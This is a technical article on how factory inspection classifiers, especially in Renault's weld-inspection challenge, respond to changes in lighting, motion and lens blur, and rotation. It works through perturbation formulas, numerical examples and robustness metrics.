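# Robustness of factory inspection classifiers to changes in lighting, blur and rotation

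## Inspection classifiers and the images they receive

An inspection classifier is a program that assigns a photograph of a manufactured part to a class such as "sound" or "defective". Companies have built such classifiers for car welds, and closely related programs for glass ampoules and shaver housings. Engineers train a classifier on photographs that people have labelled. The photographs it receives in service never exactly match these examples, because a lamp has dimmed, a conveyor shakes or a part sits a few degrees askew. Robustness is how reliably the classifier judges parts when such changes alter only the photograph.

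### From part to verdict

An inspection classifier receives its images from a chain of physical equipment. A lamp lights the part, a lens focuses the reflected light on a sensor, and the sensor turns that light into a grid of numbers that a computer stores as an image. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Research Progress of Automated Visual Surface Defect Detection*, survey such equipment for steel, aluminium and copper sheet, and stress that good lighting reduces shadow and glare and raises contrast. An inspection station also needs mechanical parts. *A Corner-Analysis-Based Method for Dimensional Inspection and Defect Detection of Glass Chamfers* describes a station that inspects the bevelled edges of glass. It has brackets, fixtures that position the glass, a mechanism that moves it and a trigger that synchronises the camera with the movement.

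Engineers choose the angle of the light to make the defects they care about visible. *In-Line Defect Detection on Painted Surfaces in Motion Using Template Matching* describes a system for water-heater covers in which the camera directly faces the painted surface and lamps low at the sides cast light across it at a shallow angle. The camera takes two pictures of each surface, one lit from the left and one from the right, because the visibility of an irregularity depends on its orientation relative to the light. The classifier receives only the photograph, which depends on the station's camera and lighting as well as on the part.

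The classifier's output determines whether the part continues down the line, goes to scrap or repair, or is checked by an operator, who decides what happens to it.

### What a classifier learns from labelled photographs

Most current inspection classifiers are neural networks. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (El Houd, El Hachem and Painvin, 2021) describes one at Faurecia, a car-parts supplier, for inspecting the four exhaust-system welds that the factory's leak test does not check. The network combines the pixel values of a photograph through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce one score for "OK" and one for "not OK", and its answer is the label with the higher score.

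Training sets the multipliers, which engineers call weights. An algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes down what a crack or a hole looks like, so the network learns whatever combinations of pixels separate the two groups of training photographs, and these may have nothing to do with the weld.

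El Houd and colleagues examined a photograph of a defective weld that a network had classified as good. They drew a heatmap over it to mark the regions that had contributed most to the network's answer, and it showed that the network had relied on the wrong part of the picture. Such a fault is hard to notice because the network had good accuracy on the dataset as a whole. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) reports a subtler case involving used parts that a factory wants to put back into service. The model had learned to treat surface irregularities as a sign of a defect, which may have been correct for the training parts, and it applied the same rule to a slightly worn casting that was still acceptable.

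To measure how good a classifier is, engineers hold back some of the labelled photographs from training, run the classifier on them and calculate the share it gets right, called the test accuracy. As in an opinion poll, the held-back photographs are a sample, so the result applies only to further photographs from the same supply. If all the training and test photographs come from the same camera under the same lamp, a classifier can score high and still fail completely under another lamp.

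One published comparison suggests how much performance may fall when conditions change between training and use. PatchCore is an anomaly detector, a relative of the classifier that trains only on sound parts and flags whatever deviates from them. On MVTec AD, a standard set of product photographs, it reaches an AUROC of 99.1%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50%. On AeBAD-S, a set in which background, lighting and viewpoint differ between training and use, PatchCore reaches 71.0%. *SPARC* (2026), which cites both figures, notes that the two sets contain different objects and defects, so an unknown part of the 28-point difference is unrelated to the changed conditions. Comparisons within a single set are better evidence, and *SPARC* reports substantial losses there too, from a changed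 viewpoint in AeBAD-S and from unfamiliar lighting in a successor to MVTec AD.

### Missed defects, false alarms and abstentions

A classifier can make two kinds of error: a missed defect, where it classifies a defective part as sound, and a false alarm, where it classifies a sound part as defective. Statisticians call these false negatives and false positives, but the terms are easy to mix up. For example, Fang and colleagues label a missed defect a "true negative" in their list of definitions.

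How serious each error is depends on the product and on what happens after inspection. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, contrast a missed bacterium in food, which can put a customer in hospital, with a missed bubble in paint. False alarms waste good parts and halt the line, and if they are frequent, staff stop trusting the system. A missed defect reaches the customer if accepted parts ship straight away, but a more accurate check after the classifier may catch it, which lets the factory concentrate on avoiding false alarms.

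Many systems allow a third outcome, abstention, in which the classifier returns "unknown" and the image goes to a human operator. Abstention takes some of the operator's time, so it is useful only if the classifier abstains on the images it would otherwise get wrong. This is hard to achieve with unfamiliar images. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, point out that a model trained on few examples may assign a familiar label to an unfamiliar defect with high confidence.

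Images of defects are usually scarce. Wheat and colleagues note that the share of defective parts in mass manufacturing can easily fall below 1%. In a public dataset from a Bosch production line, it is 0.6% of about 1.18 million records. Earlier checks often remove the worst parts before they reach the camera. Some defects show up only in tests that destroy the part, so factories run those tests on few parts. A factory can damage parts on purpose to get more images, but artificial damage may not look like natural defects.

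The shortage affects testing at least as much as training. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had 24 real photographs on which to test a classifier for three types of printing defect on Philips electric shavers. Their best accuracy was 0.833, or 20 correct out of 24, so one more error would have lowered it by about four percentage points.

### The Renault weld inspection

The most fully documented public case comes from Renault. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes the task of deciding from a photograph whether a welding seam on a car body is acceptable. A human operator currently inspects every weld, for legal reasons related to the safety of the car's users. Renault wants a classifier to check the welds first and clear the plainly good ones, so that the operator has fewer to inspect.

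The classifier can answer OK (the weld is normal), KO (it has a defect) or UNKNOWN (the classifier abstains). Both KO and UNKNOWN send the photograph to the operator. With KO, the operator would also like to be told where in the image the defect is. No one checks a photograph marked OK, so a missed defect passes unchecked, whereas a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check. The foundation says in one place that a defective weld must never be marked OK, and in another that minimising such errors is a primary objective. The first requirement is considerably stronger, because no amount of testing on sample photographs can establish that an error will never occur.

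The classifier receives the photograph, its resolution and the name of the seam. It must answer within a twelfth of a second. It may also return a probability for each answer and a score for how far the image lies outside the conditions the classifier is meant for.

Two sets of photographs are public. The first comes from a 2025 competition that IRT SystemX, a French research institute, organised with Renault's support and the foundation's sponsorship, according to the institute's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025). The competition's main page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, lists 22,851 images of three seams, of which 500 (2.2%) are KO. A program that labelled every image OK would therefore be right 97.8% of the time and miss every defect. The scoring rules penalise a missed defect far more than any other error because it affects safety.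 The organisers set aside a representative fifth of the images for the standard test. That fifth contains about 100 KO welds, so each missed defect raises the miss rate by about one percentage point.

The foundation's later release is larger, with about 114,000 images of 12 seams, though its description gives slightly different totals in different places. Roughly 1,600 of the images (1.4%) are labelled KO, meaning defective, an average of about 130 per seam. Two groups of people, whom the foundation calls experts and operators, labelled the images, so the "true" state of a weld in this data is a human judgement.

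The foundation also states the conditions under which the classifier has to work, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). The classifier must return UNKNOWN for any image outside the ODD.

| Property | Required operating range |
|---|---|
| Luminosity of the image | 60 to 140 "lumens" |
| Blur from vibration of the line | variable, with no figure |
| Rotation of the seam in the image | −10° to 10° |
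| Shift of the part | up to 5 mm, about 100 pixels depending on seam and camera |

Rotation and shift are clear enough. A shift of 100 pixels is about 5% of the width of a full-HD image, or 10% for the photographs with half that resolution. Luminosity is harder to interpret, because the lumen measures the visible light that a source emits, while a stored image has pixel values. *Dataset Description*, the competition's guide to its data, records luminosity as a percentage. The range from 60 to 140 could be a percentage of some normal brightness, with 100 as the ordinary picture, but this is a guess.

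For blur and light, the organisers in practice use a different limit. In the competition's *FAQ*, they told competitors that an image leaves the ODD when a person can no longer see the weld because the image is too blurred, dark or bright. This limit is unrelated to the numerical blur and luminosity values supplied with each image. They count an image with an obstacle in it as inside the ODD if the weld area remains visible, and they called a very dark image ambiguous, probably just outside. The criterion is sensible for a system that passes doubtful images to a person, but it gives engineers no number to test against, and two engineers may set the limit differently.

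### What varies while the station stays fixed

Even when a factory camera is fixed in place, its images can vary because the lamps age. *Development of an LED reference light source* (2010) reports that ageing changed both the total output of blue LEDs and the direction in which they emitted light. A light meter at the side of the lamp could not correct for this, because the light at the side and the light straight ahead drifted differently. For a station that uses grazing light to reveal flaws, the change in direction may matter more than the dimming. *A Multi-Parameter Inspection Platform for Transparent Packaging Containers* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also lists drift in lamp colour among the common disturbances on production lines.

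Stray light also affects the images. Daylight through a roof window changes with the hour and the season, and passing people and machines cast shadows. The effect is strong on bare metal because a smooth surface produces bright highlights and deep shadows that a program can wrongly detect as edges. Dirt on the lens and anything lying on the part also alter the image. Fang and colleagues report that water droplets on steel strip cause frequent false alarms.

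Vibration and line speed blur the image because the part moves while the sensor is collecting light. The water-heater covers travel at 3.2 metres a minute, which is about a twentieth of a millimetre in a thousandth of a second. That distance is about one pixel at the scale of the Renault photographs, where 5 mm corresponds to about 100 pixels. In the same time, a shake ten times as fast would smear edges over about ten pixels, which could be enough to hide a fine crack. The image can also go out of focus if a lens works loose or the part sits nearer to the camera than it should. This softens the whole image without streaking it in a particular direction.

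Finally, parts are not always in the same position when they are photographed. Ampoules wobble on their conveyor, and a car body can stop a few millimetres short. The fixtures limit this variation but do not eliminate it, which is presumably why Renault's operating range includes a shift and a rotation.

The kind of error that a change in lighting causes depends on the method. An anomaly detector compares each part with the good parts in its training photographs, so altered light tends to make good parts look abnormal. *NFAD* (2026) describes these errors as false alarms. A classifier trained on both good and defective parts can err in either direction, because a shadow may resemble a crack and a dark image may hide one.

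For the test described in *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers went through Renault's own photographs by hand and picked out those with too much blur, extreme lighting, or an object blocking the view of the weld.

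## How brightness, motion blur, Gaussian blur and rotation change an image

Accidentally bad photographs are scarce, and nobody controlled how dark or blurred they would be. Engineers therefore also make altered copies of good photographs to measure how a classifier's answers change as conditions get worse. They make each copy by applying a perturbation, a change with a stated form and a numerical strength, or severity, such as a rotation by 5 degrees.

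A computed disturbance imitates the look of a real one, but disturbances with different causes can look alike. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies image degradations both by where they arise and by what they look like. They can arise in the environment, the lens and sensor, image processing or data transfer. For example, a badly focused lens, a moving part and smoothing by the camera's software all produce soft images, but focus blur depends on the lens opening and the distance, while motion blur depends on speed and exposure time. Becker and colleagues argue that a program that works on images with computed Gaussian blur may still fail when the blur comes from a lens or from movement.

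The cause of a disturbance also limits how severe it can be at a given station. An engineer can calculate the maximum length of motion blur from the line speed and exposure time, but blur in general has no upper limit.

### Brightness

The numbers in a greyscale photograph usually run from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour photograph consists of three such grids of numbers. If I(x, y) is the number in column x and row y, three formulas are in common use for making the image brighter or darker:

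- Offset: I′(x, y) = clip(I(x, y) + b)
- Gain: I′(x, y) = clip(g × I(x, y))
- Gamma: I′(x, y) = 255 × (I(x, y) / 255)^γ

"Clip" sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. The severity is b, g or γ, and a γ below 1 brightens the image. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), a paper on programs that locate body joints in photographs, combines an offset and a gain in one formula.

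Gain suits a weaker lamp or a shorter exposure, because both reduce the light at every pixel by the same fraction. *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) models camera exposure this way, with gains from 0.25 to 4. An offset models stray light spread evenly across the image. Gamma changes the middle tones and leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. *Detection and Classification of Industrial Signal Lights for Factory Floors* (Nilsson, Jakobsen and Alonso-Fernandez, 2020) uses gamma to simulate lighting changes, with values of 0.5 and 0.25 for brighter images and 1.5 and 2.5 for darker ones.

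The effect on a defect depends on the formula and on how bright the surrounding metal is. A defect is visible because it differs from that metal. The table shows the effect of several severities on two invented defects, a pore on brightly lit metal and a hairline crack in a shaded area.

| Change | Bright metal / pore | Difference | Shaded metal / crack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 / 150 | 50 | 60 / 20 | 40 |
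| Offset +80 | 255 / 230 | 25 | 140 / 100 | 40 |
| Offset −60 | 140 / 90 | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Gain 1.4 | 255 / 210 | 45 | 84 / 28 | 56 |
| Gain 0.6 | 120 / 90 | 30 | 36 / 12 | 24 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 240 / 223 | 17 | 178 / 135 | 43 |
| Gamma 2.5 | 139 / 68 | 71 | 7 / 0 | 7 |

Darkening with a gamma of 2.5 makes the pore stand out more and almost erases the crack. Knowing only that an image is darker is therefore not enough to predict which defects a classifier will miss.

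Clipping can erase a defect from the image. After an offset of −60, the crack and the shaded metal around it both have the value 0. A flawless piece of the same metal would look identical, so no classifier could tell the two apart. Without clipping, a program can undo an offset or a gain almost exactly, and some routinely do so by subtracting the image's average value and dividing by its spread. Renault's luminosity range of 60 to 140 is probably a percentage. If so, its upper end is a gain of 1.4, which clips every pixel that started above 182.

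A computed change in brightness can also differ from a real one because the original photograph contains clipped pixels. If a highlight on the weld has the value 255, a gain of 0.6 turns it into a flat grey patch of 153, whereas a real lamp at 60% output might have shown the metal surface under the highlight. Many cameras also convert light into stored values along a curve. With a typical curve (a gamma of 1/2.2), dimming a lamp to 60% of its output reduces the stored values to about 79% of their former level, so a tester has to say whether "60%" refers to the light or to the stored values.

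All three formulas treat every pixel alike. Two neighbouring pixels with equal values still have equal values afterwards, so a smooth patch of metal stays smooth. Shadows and glare act on only part of the image. A more realistic model would need a separate gain and offset for each position:

I′(x, y) = clip(g(x, y) × I(x, y) + b(x, y))

At the border of a shadow, g drops suddenly, which creates an edge in the image that does not exist on the part. Glare is a large b in a small area, often large enough to clip every pixel there. On bare metal, both effects move when the part tilts slightly, because smooth metal reflects a lamp much like a mirror. A classifier that tolerates every uniform change in the table may therefore still fail under a shadow or glare.

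### Motion blur

If a part moves during the exposure, the short time in which the sensor collects light, each point on it leaves a streak. The length of the streak in pixels is

L = v × t / s

where v is the speed of the part relative to the camera, t is the exposure time and s is the width of metal that one pixel covers. At the scale that the European Trustworthy AI Foundation gives for the Renault photographs, s is about 0.05 mm. For illustration, take a line speed of 0.5 metres per second and an exposure of one millisecond. The part moves 0.5 mm during the exposure, and the streak is 10 pixels long.

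To imitate the streak, a program replaces each pixel with the average of L pixels in a row along the direction of motion. For horizontal motion the formula is

I′(x, y) = [I(x, y) + I(x − 1, y) + … + I(x − L + 1, y)] / L

Motion blur is a convolution, an operation that replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using a grid of weights called the kernel. For motion blur, the kernel is a line of L equal weights, and the severity has two parts, the line's length and its direction.

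How much motion blur fades a crack depends strongly on the crack's direction. For example, a crack might be 2 pixels (0.1 mm) wide and 50 grey levels darker than the metal. If it runs across the direction of motion, each average of ten pixels contains at most two crack pixels, so the difference falls from 50 to 10 and the crack becomes a faint band 11 pixels wide. If a long crack runs along the direction of motion, the program averages crack pixels only with each other, and the difference stays at 50. For a pore 2 pixels wide, the difference falls to 10 whatever the direction of motion.

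Nilsson and colleagues blurred their images only horizontally, by 10 and 20 pixels. Their largest images of signal lights were 20 pixels wide, so even the 10-pixel blur covered at least half the width of each image. In a full-HD weld photograph, 10 pixels are about 0.5% of the width. A blur length in pixels is therefore informative only together with the size of the object the classifier has to detect.

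Shortening the exposure to 0.1 milliseconds shrinks the streak in the example to one pixel, but the sensor then collects only a tenth of the light. The camera can amplify the signal to restore the brightness, but this also amplifies the noise. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly, typically by the square root of the average count. A pixel that collects an average of 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 1,000 varies by about 32, or 3.2%. A faint crack that reflects 5% less light than the metal therefore differs from it by five times the noise in the long exposure, but by only 1.6 times the noise in the short one. Darkening a clean photograph in software does not reproduce this effect, because it reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor.

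The factory can instead buy a stronger lamp or a flash. It can also open the lens wider, but the part is then in focus over a smaller range of distances.

Vibration, which the foundation gives as the cause of blur at Renault, can make successive photographs from one station range from sharp to badly smeared. If a part vibrates at 50 cycles per second and moves 1.6 mm to either side, it travels at about 0.5 metres per second in the middle of its swing, and a one-millisecond exposure blurs it by 10 pixels. At the end of the swing the part almost stands still, and the same exposure blurs it by less than half a pixel. Over an exposure that lasts a whole cycle, the line kernel is also the wrong shape, because the part spends more time near the ends of its path than in the middle.

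### Gaussian blur and real lenses

Gaussian blur softens an image equally in all directions. It is a convolution whose weights fall off with distance from the centre along a bell curve:

G(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / (2σ²)) / (2πσ²)

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in pixels. The width σ (sigma) sets the severity, and about 86% of the weight lies within 2σ of the centre. Nilsson and colleagues used a σ of 1.5 pixels for moderate loss of focus and 3 pixels for severe loss. The next table shows the greatest difference from the surrounding metal that remains when these two values of σ, and their two lengths of motion blur, are applied to the crack and the pore from the previous example.

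| Blur | Crack across the motion | Crack along the motion | Pore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Motion, 10 pixels | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Motion, 20 pixels | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.5 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Gaussian, σ = 3 | 13 | 13 | 3 |

Gaussian blur reduces the contrast of a pore much more than that of a crack of the same width. The blur mixes bright pixels from the surrounding sound metal into a pore from every direction, but into a long crack mainly from its two sides. A classifier could therefore still find cracks under a blur that hides pores.

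Gaussian blur is convenient to compute, but a real lens blurs differently. The lecture notes *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) treat an object as a collection of points, each of which the camera spreads into a small pattern called the point spread function. If the pattern is the same everywhere, the blurred photograph is the convolution of the sharp one with that pattern, so the blur depends on the pattern's shape.

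For a lens that is out of focus, the simplest answer is a disc. Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, describe how light rays from a point fail to meet on the sensor and instead form a patch known as the circle of confusion. Similar triangles give its approximate diameter, measured on the part:

c = A × Δ / d

A is the width of the lens opening, d is the distance from the lens to the part and Δ is the distance from the part to the plane of sharp focus. With an opening of 10 mm, a distance of 500 mm and a focus error of 10 mm, c is 0.2 mm, or 4 pixels at the Renault scale. Doubling the width of the opening lets in four times as much light but also doubles c, so the wider lens in the previous example blurs out-of-focus parts more.

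A Gaussian with a σ of 1 pixel has the same overall spread as this disc but fades gradually, while the disc has a sharp border. The difference is visible in fine texture such as brushing marks, where a disc can swap light and dark stripes at certain spacings but a Gaussian only makes them fainter.

Lenses also have aberrations, faults that stop even a well-focused lens from bringing light to a perfect point. Astigmatism stretches the point, coma gives it a tail, and trefoil pulls it into three corners. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, tested whether a disc can adequately replace these shapes. They described each aberration with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of functions for the distortion of a light wave across a round lens opening, and calculated the resulting kernel separately for each colour. They then sized each kernel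 to reduce sharpness about as much as the corresponding disc, so that they would mainly be comparing shapes.

The test covered 70 neural networks and a million blurred images, made from 50,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. Accuracy under lens aberrations often differed strongly from accuracy under disc-shaped blur of matched size, and the ranking of the networks changed with the type of blur. Müller and colleagues conclude that disc-shaped blur is a weak guide to robustness against real lens faults. Training networks on images with aberrations helped against all the blurs, but least against disc-shaped blur, which the training had not included.

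The result is good evidence that the shape of a blur matters to neural networks in general, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in a factory. Two differently shaped kernels can never be matched exactly in strength, so some of the difference may come from strength rather than shape. Müller and colleagues also note that their stronger kernels are larger than the blur normally found across a whole photograph. They applied one aberration at a time, with the same kernel over the entire image. A real lens mixes aberrations, so *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) models blur with a different kernel for each image patch and colour. Because blur varies across the image, a weld a few millimetres out of position is also blurred slightly differently. The blur may also change during a work shift, since heat makes the parts of a lens expand.

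Many test programs offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but the same level can mean different amounts of blur in different programs. Becker and colleagues measured how much two programs altered the same photographs, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in decibels that is higher when two images differ less. Level 3 in the milder program gave 27.4 decibels, almost the same as level 1 in the other (27.5). Level 1 in the milder program left the images unchanged. The claim that a classifier "withstands level 3 blur" is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the program's name or, better, the value of σ.

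The measured difference between two images is a poor guide to changes in small defects. If a four-pixel pore is erased from a full-HD photograph, and each pixel changes by 50 grey levels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 71 decibels. By this measure, the change is far smaller than the mildest visible blur, yet it makes a defective part look sound. Becker and colleagues present such measures as descriptions of an image change and caution against treating them as measures of how difficult a task is.

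Changes in brightness can also affect measurements of blur. According to *Dataset Description*, the organisers of the Renault competition label a photograph "blur" if its sharpness score is below 950. They computed the score with OpenCV, an image-processing library. Programmers usually measure sharpness in OpenCV by calculating the variance of the Laplacian, which reflects how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. If the organisers did the same, multiplying every pixel value by a gain multiplies the score by the square of that gain. A photograph that scored 2,000 would score 720 at a gain of 0.6 and be labelled "blur", even though its focus had not changed.

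### Rotation

A part that sits askew in its fixture appears at an angle in the photograph. To imitate this, a program works backwards: for each pixel (x′, y′) of the new image it calculates which point (x, y) of the original belongs there. For a rotation by an angle θ about a centre (p, q), the map is

x = p + (x′ − p) cos θ + (y′ − q) sin θ

y = q − (x′ − p) sin θ + (y′ − q) cos θ

The rotation angle defines the severity, but the centre of rotation also matters. At 10 degrees, the limit of Renault's operating range, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves by 17 pixels, and a point at the side edge of a full-HD image moves by about 167. Rotating a photograph about its middle therefore also shifts any weld that is not in the middle.

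The calculated point (x, y) usually falls between pixels, so the program has to estimate, or interpolate, a value there. The common bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. In the worst case, when the point falls exactly between four pixels, a pore one pixel wide and 50 grey levels darker than the metal becomes only 12.5 levels darker. An equally dark hairline crack one pixel wide looks beaded, because its difference from the metal varies between 25 and 50 levels along its length. A real camera already spreads a fine crack across neighbouring pixels, and the computed rotation averages them again. A rotation test therefore also tests the effect of very slight blur. Using the value of the nearest pixel avoids this averaging but gives the crack jagged edges.

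Rotation also leaves empty wedges at the corners, where the new image covers areas outside the old one. In a full-HD photograph, they take up about 9% of the area at 10 degrees and about 21% at 30 degrees, the largest angle that *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* lists for its rotation test. A program can fill the wedges with black, extend or mirror the border, or crop the picture. None of these matches a real photograph, in which the camera would have recorded more of the fixture or the car body. If a network was trained without black wedges, the wedges rather than the angle of the weld might cause it to give a wrong answer.

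Lighting causes the largest difference between a real rotation and a computed one. When a part turns in its fixture, the lamp stays where it is, so shadows and highlights fall differently on the metal. A computed rotation turns the shadows and highlights along with the part. For a shallow groove in a matt surface under grazing light, contrast is roughly proportional to the sine of the angle between the groove and the direction of the light. If turning the part reduces that angle from 20 to 10 degrees, the groove loses about half its contrast, whereas a computed rotation leaves the contrast almost unchanged. On shiny metal the real change can be more abrupt, since a highlight may jump to another place or vanish.

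Becker and colleagues list rotation as a geometric effect that comes mainly from image processing. This is true of rotation applied by software, but in a factory the rotation comes from the position of the part. The formula covers only rotation about the camera's line of sight. A part that tips towards the camera changes in apparent shape, and one end may go out of focus.

### The order of combined perturbations

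When a program applies several disturbances to one photograph, their order can change the result. The crack in the earlier example is 2 pixels wide, with a value of 150 in metal of 200. If the program first applies a 10-pixel motion blur across the crack, the crack's value rises to 190. An offset of +80 then pushes both the crack and the metal past the limit of 255, so both are clipped to 255 and the crack disappears. If the program applies the offset first, the metal is clipped to 255 and the crack reaches 230. The blur then raises the crack to 250, so it remains faintly visible against the metal.

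In a real camera, motion and the lens blur the light before the sensor reaches its limit, so the order that erases the crack is the realistic one here. A program should likewise rotate the part before adding motion blur, because the conveyor moves in a fixed direction however the part lies on it. If the blur comes first, the streaks turn with the part. The program should add noise after the blur, since blurring a noisy image smooths the noise away. Becker and colleagues recommend that testers always report the order, and the Renault metadata has a field for it.

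Lee and colleagues follow the physical sequence in their own program. They start from sharp raw sensor images, convert them to values proportional to light, apply the blur, add noise and then process the result into an ordinary photograph. Blurring the light values instead of the finished photograph matters most near highlights. If a streak mixes equal amounts of black and full white, averaging the photograph's pixel values gives about 128, while averaging the light and then applying a typical camera curve gives about 186. Blurring the finished photograph therefore makes smeared highlights too dark.

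### Whether computed images can replace photographs

There is evidence that simple computed perturbations can be useful despite these omissions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how networks that label every pixel of a road scene perform on computed corruptions and on real photographs taken in adverse conditions. It reports a very strong correlation between the two and concludes that researchers need not collect photographs in bad conditions.

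That conclusion goes too far for an inspection station. A correlation across networks shows that networks that do better on computed images also tend to do better on real ones. A factory needs to know how many errors to expect, and that number may still differ between computed and real images. The strong correlation also concerns an average over many kinds of corruption, whereas Müller and colleagues found that rankings changed between one kind of blur and another. Both findings can hold, because the effects of individual corruptions may cancel out in an average. They don't cancel out when a factory has to deal with one particular lamp and one particular lens, as is usually the case. Road scenes also lack the grazing light and mirror-like metal that make computed rotations and brightness changes least realistic.

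Engineers can create many of these disturbances on purpose at an inspection station, which is an advantage over a road. They can dim the lamp by a known amount or turn a weld by 5 degrees in its fixture, photograph it again and compare the result with the computed copy. But Lee and colleagues point out that when photographers change the lens opening to get a sharp and a blurred version of a scene, the brightness often changes too, the two images may not line up, and the "sharp" one can still contain some blur. A difference in a classifier's answers to the two images may therefore not be due to focus alone.

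## What it means for an inspection classifier to be robust

Suppose a classifier marks a weld as defective in the original photograph and in a copy rotated by 5 degrees. Its answers are consistent, and if the weld really is defective, they are also correct. An engineer can check consistency by comparing the two answers, but has to know the true state of the weld to check correctness. A classifier can be consistent without being correct, so a claim of robustness means little unless it is clear which property was tested.

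### Stable answers and right answers

Let x be a photograph, y the true state of the part in it and f(x) the classifier's answer. T(x, c) is the same photograph after a perturbation of severity c, and C is the set of severities under test. Two properties then have short definitions:

- Prediction stability: f(T(x, c)) = f(x) for every c in C.
- Correctness preservation: if f(x) = y, then f(T(x, c)) = y for every c in C.

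Neither definition requires the classifier to label the original photograph correctly. The table shows the consequences for a cracked weld, where KO (defective) is the correct label and OK (sound) is a missed defect.

| Answer at 0° | Answer at 5° | Stable? | Correctness preserved? | Right at both angles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KO | KO | yes | yes | yes |
| KO | OK | no | no | no |
| OK | KO | no | yes | no |
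| OK | OK | yes | yes | no |

The two rows that begin with OK satisfy correctness preservation only because the classifier was already wrong before the rotation. If it labels the defective weld OK at both angles, it misses the defect, and no stability test can reveal the error. A change from OK to KO fails the stability test even though the rotation corrected the error.

In the last column, the classifier must label the original image correctly and keep that label under the permitted changes. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the share of examples that meet both conditions "astuteness", and argues that it is the better measure when both accuracy and robustness matter. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) points out that astuteness equals test accuracy when no change is permitted.

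Even a useless classifier can have high astuteness. A program that labels every image in the Renault competition "OK" never changes its answer, so its astuteness equals its accuracy of 97.8%. Its astuteness on the defective welds alone is zero. Engineers should therefore calculate every measure of robustness separately for sound and defective parts.

Stability is still worth measuring because doing so requires no labels, which are scarce once a classifier is in service. Ranking classifiers by stability can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured both for 21 networks that recognise everyday objects. Under random pixel noise, one network classified more images correctly than another but changed its answers more often.

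Renault also allows a third answer, UNKNOWN. If the answer for a defective weld changes from KO to UNKNOWN, the photograph still reaches the operator, whereas a change from KO to OK lets the defect through. A stability score that counts both changes equally is therefore of little use to the factory.

Few classifiers will be perfectly stable, so a practical requirement has to include a tolerance. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes how Confiance.ai, a French research programme, states a requirement as the largest deviation in the classifier's behaviour that is tolerable at a given intensity of perturbation. The programme tried this on weld inspection, among other cases, but keeps the results confidential. The tolerance also depends on which metric the engineers apply it to.

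### Average, worst severity and every severity

A test with many photographs and many severities produces a large grid of right and wrong answers. Let A(c) be the share of photographs that the classifier gets right at severity c. Engineers can summarise the grid in at least three ways:

- Average accuracy is the mean of A(c) over all the severities.
- Worst-severity accuracy is the smallest A(c).
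- Per-image robustness is the share of photographs that the classifier gets right at every severity.

Here is an invented test with five welds and five angles.

| Weld | −10° | −5° | 0° | 5° | 10° | Right at every angle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| B | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| C | right | wrong | right | right | right | no |
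| D | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| E | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| Share right | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The average accuracy is 80%, the worst-severity accuracy is 60% and the per-image robustness is 20%. Per-image robustness can never exceed worst-severity accuracy, because a weld classified correctly at every angle is also classified correctly at the worst one. It can be far lower if different welds are misclassified at different angles. With 20 severities and 95% accuracy at each, per-image robustness could be 95% if the same welds are misclassified every time, or zero if a different twentieth of them is misclassified at each severity.

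A photograph that fails under mild blur probably tends to fail under strong blur too, since a crack that has disappeared rarely comes back as blur increases. Rotation behaves differently. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated everyday photographs by up to 30 degrees either way, trying 31 angles on each. The photographs came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide.

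| Standard network | Unrotated | Random angle | Right at all 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% |

Accuracy at a random angle estimates average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the per-image figure was about a third of that average. The networks are old and the angles go up to three times Renault's limit, so the gap may be a different size for welds. The angles at which a network misclassified a given photograph did not form one continuous range, so it could be wrong at one angle and right again at a larger one. Testing a weld classifier only at −10 and 10 degrees could therefore miss failures at angles in between.

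Training on rotated and shifted images raised the per-image figure to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 47.3% on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unrotated photographs by ten points.

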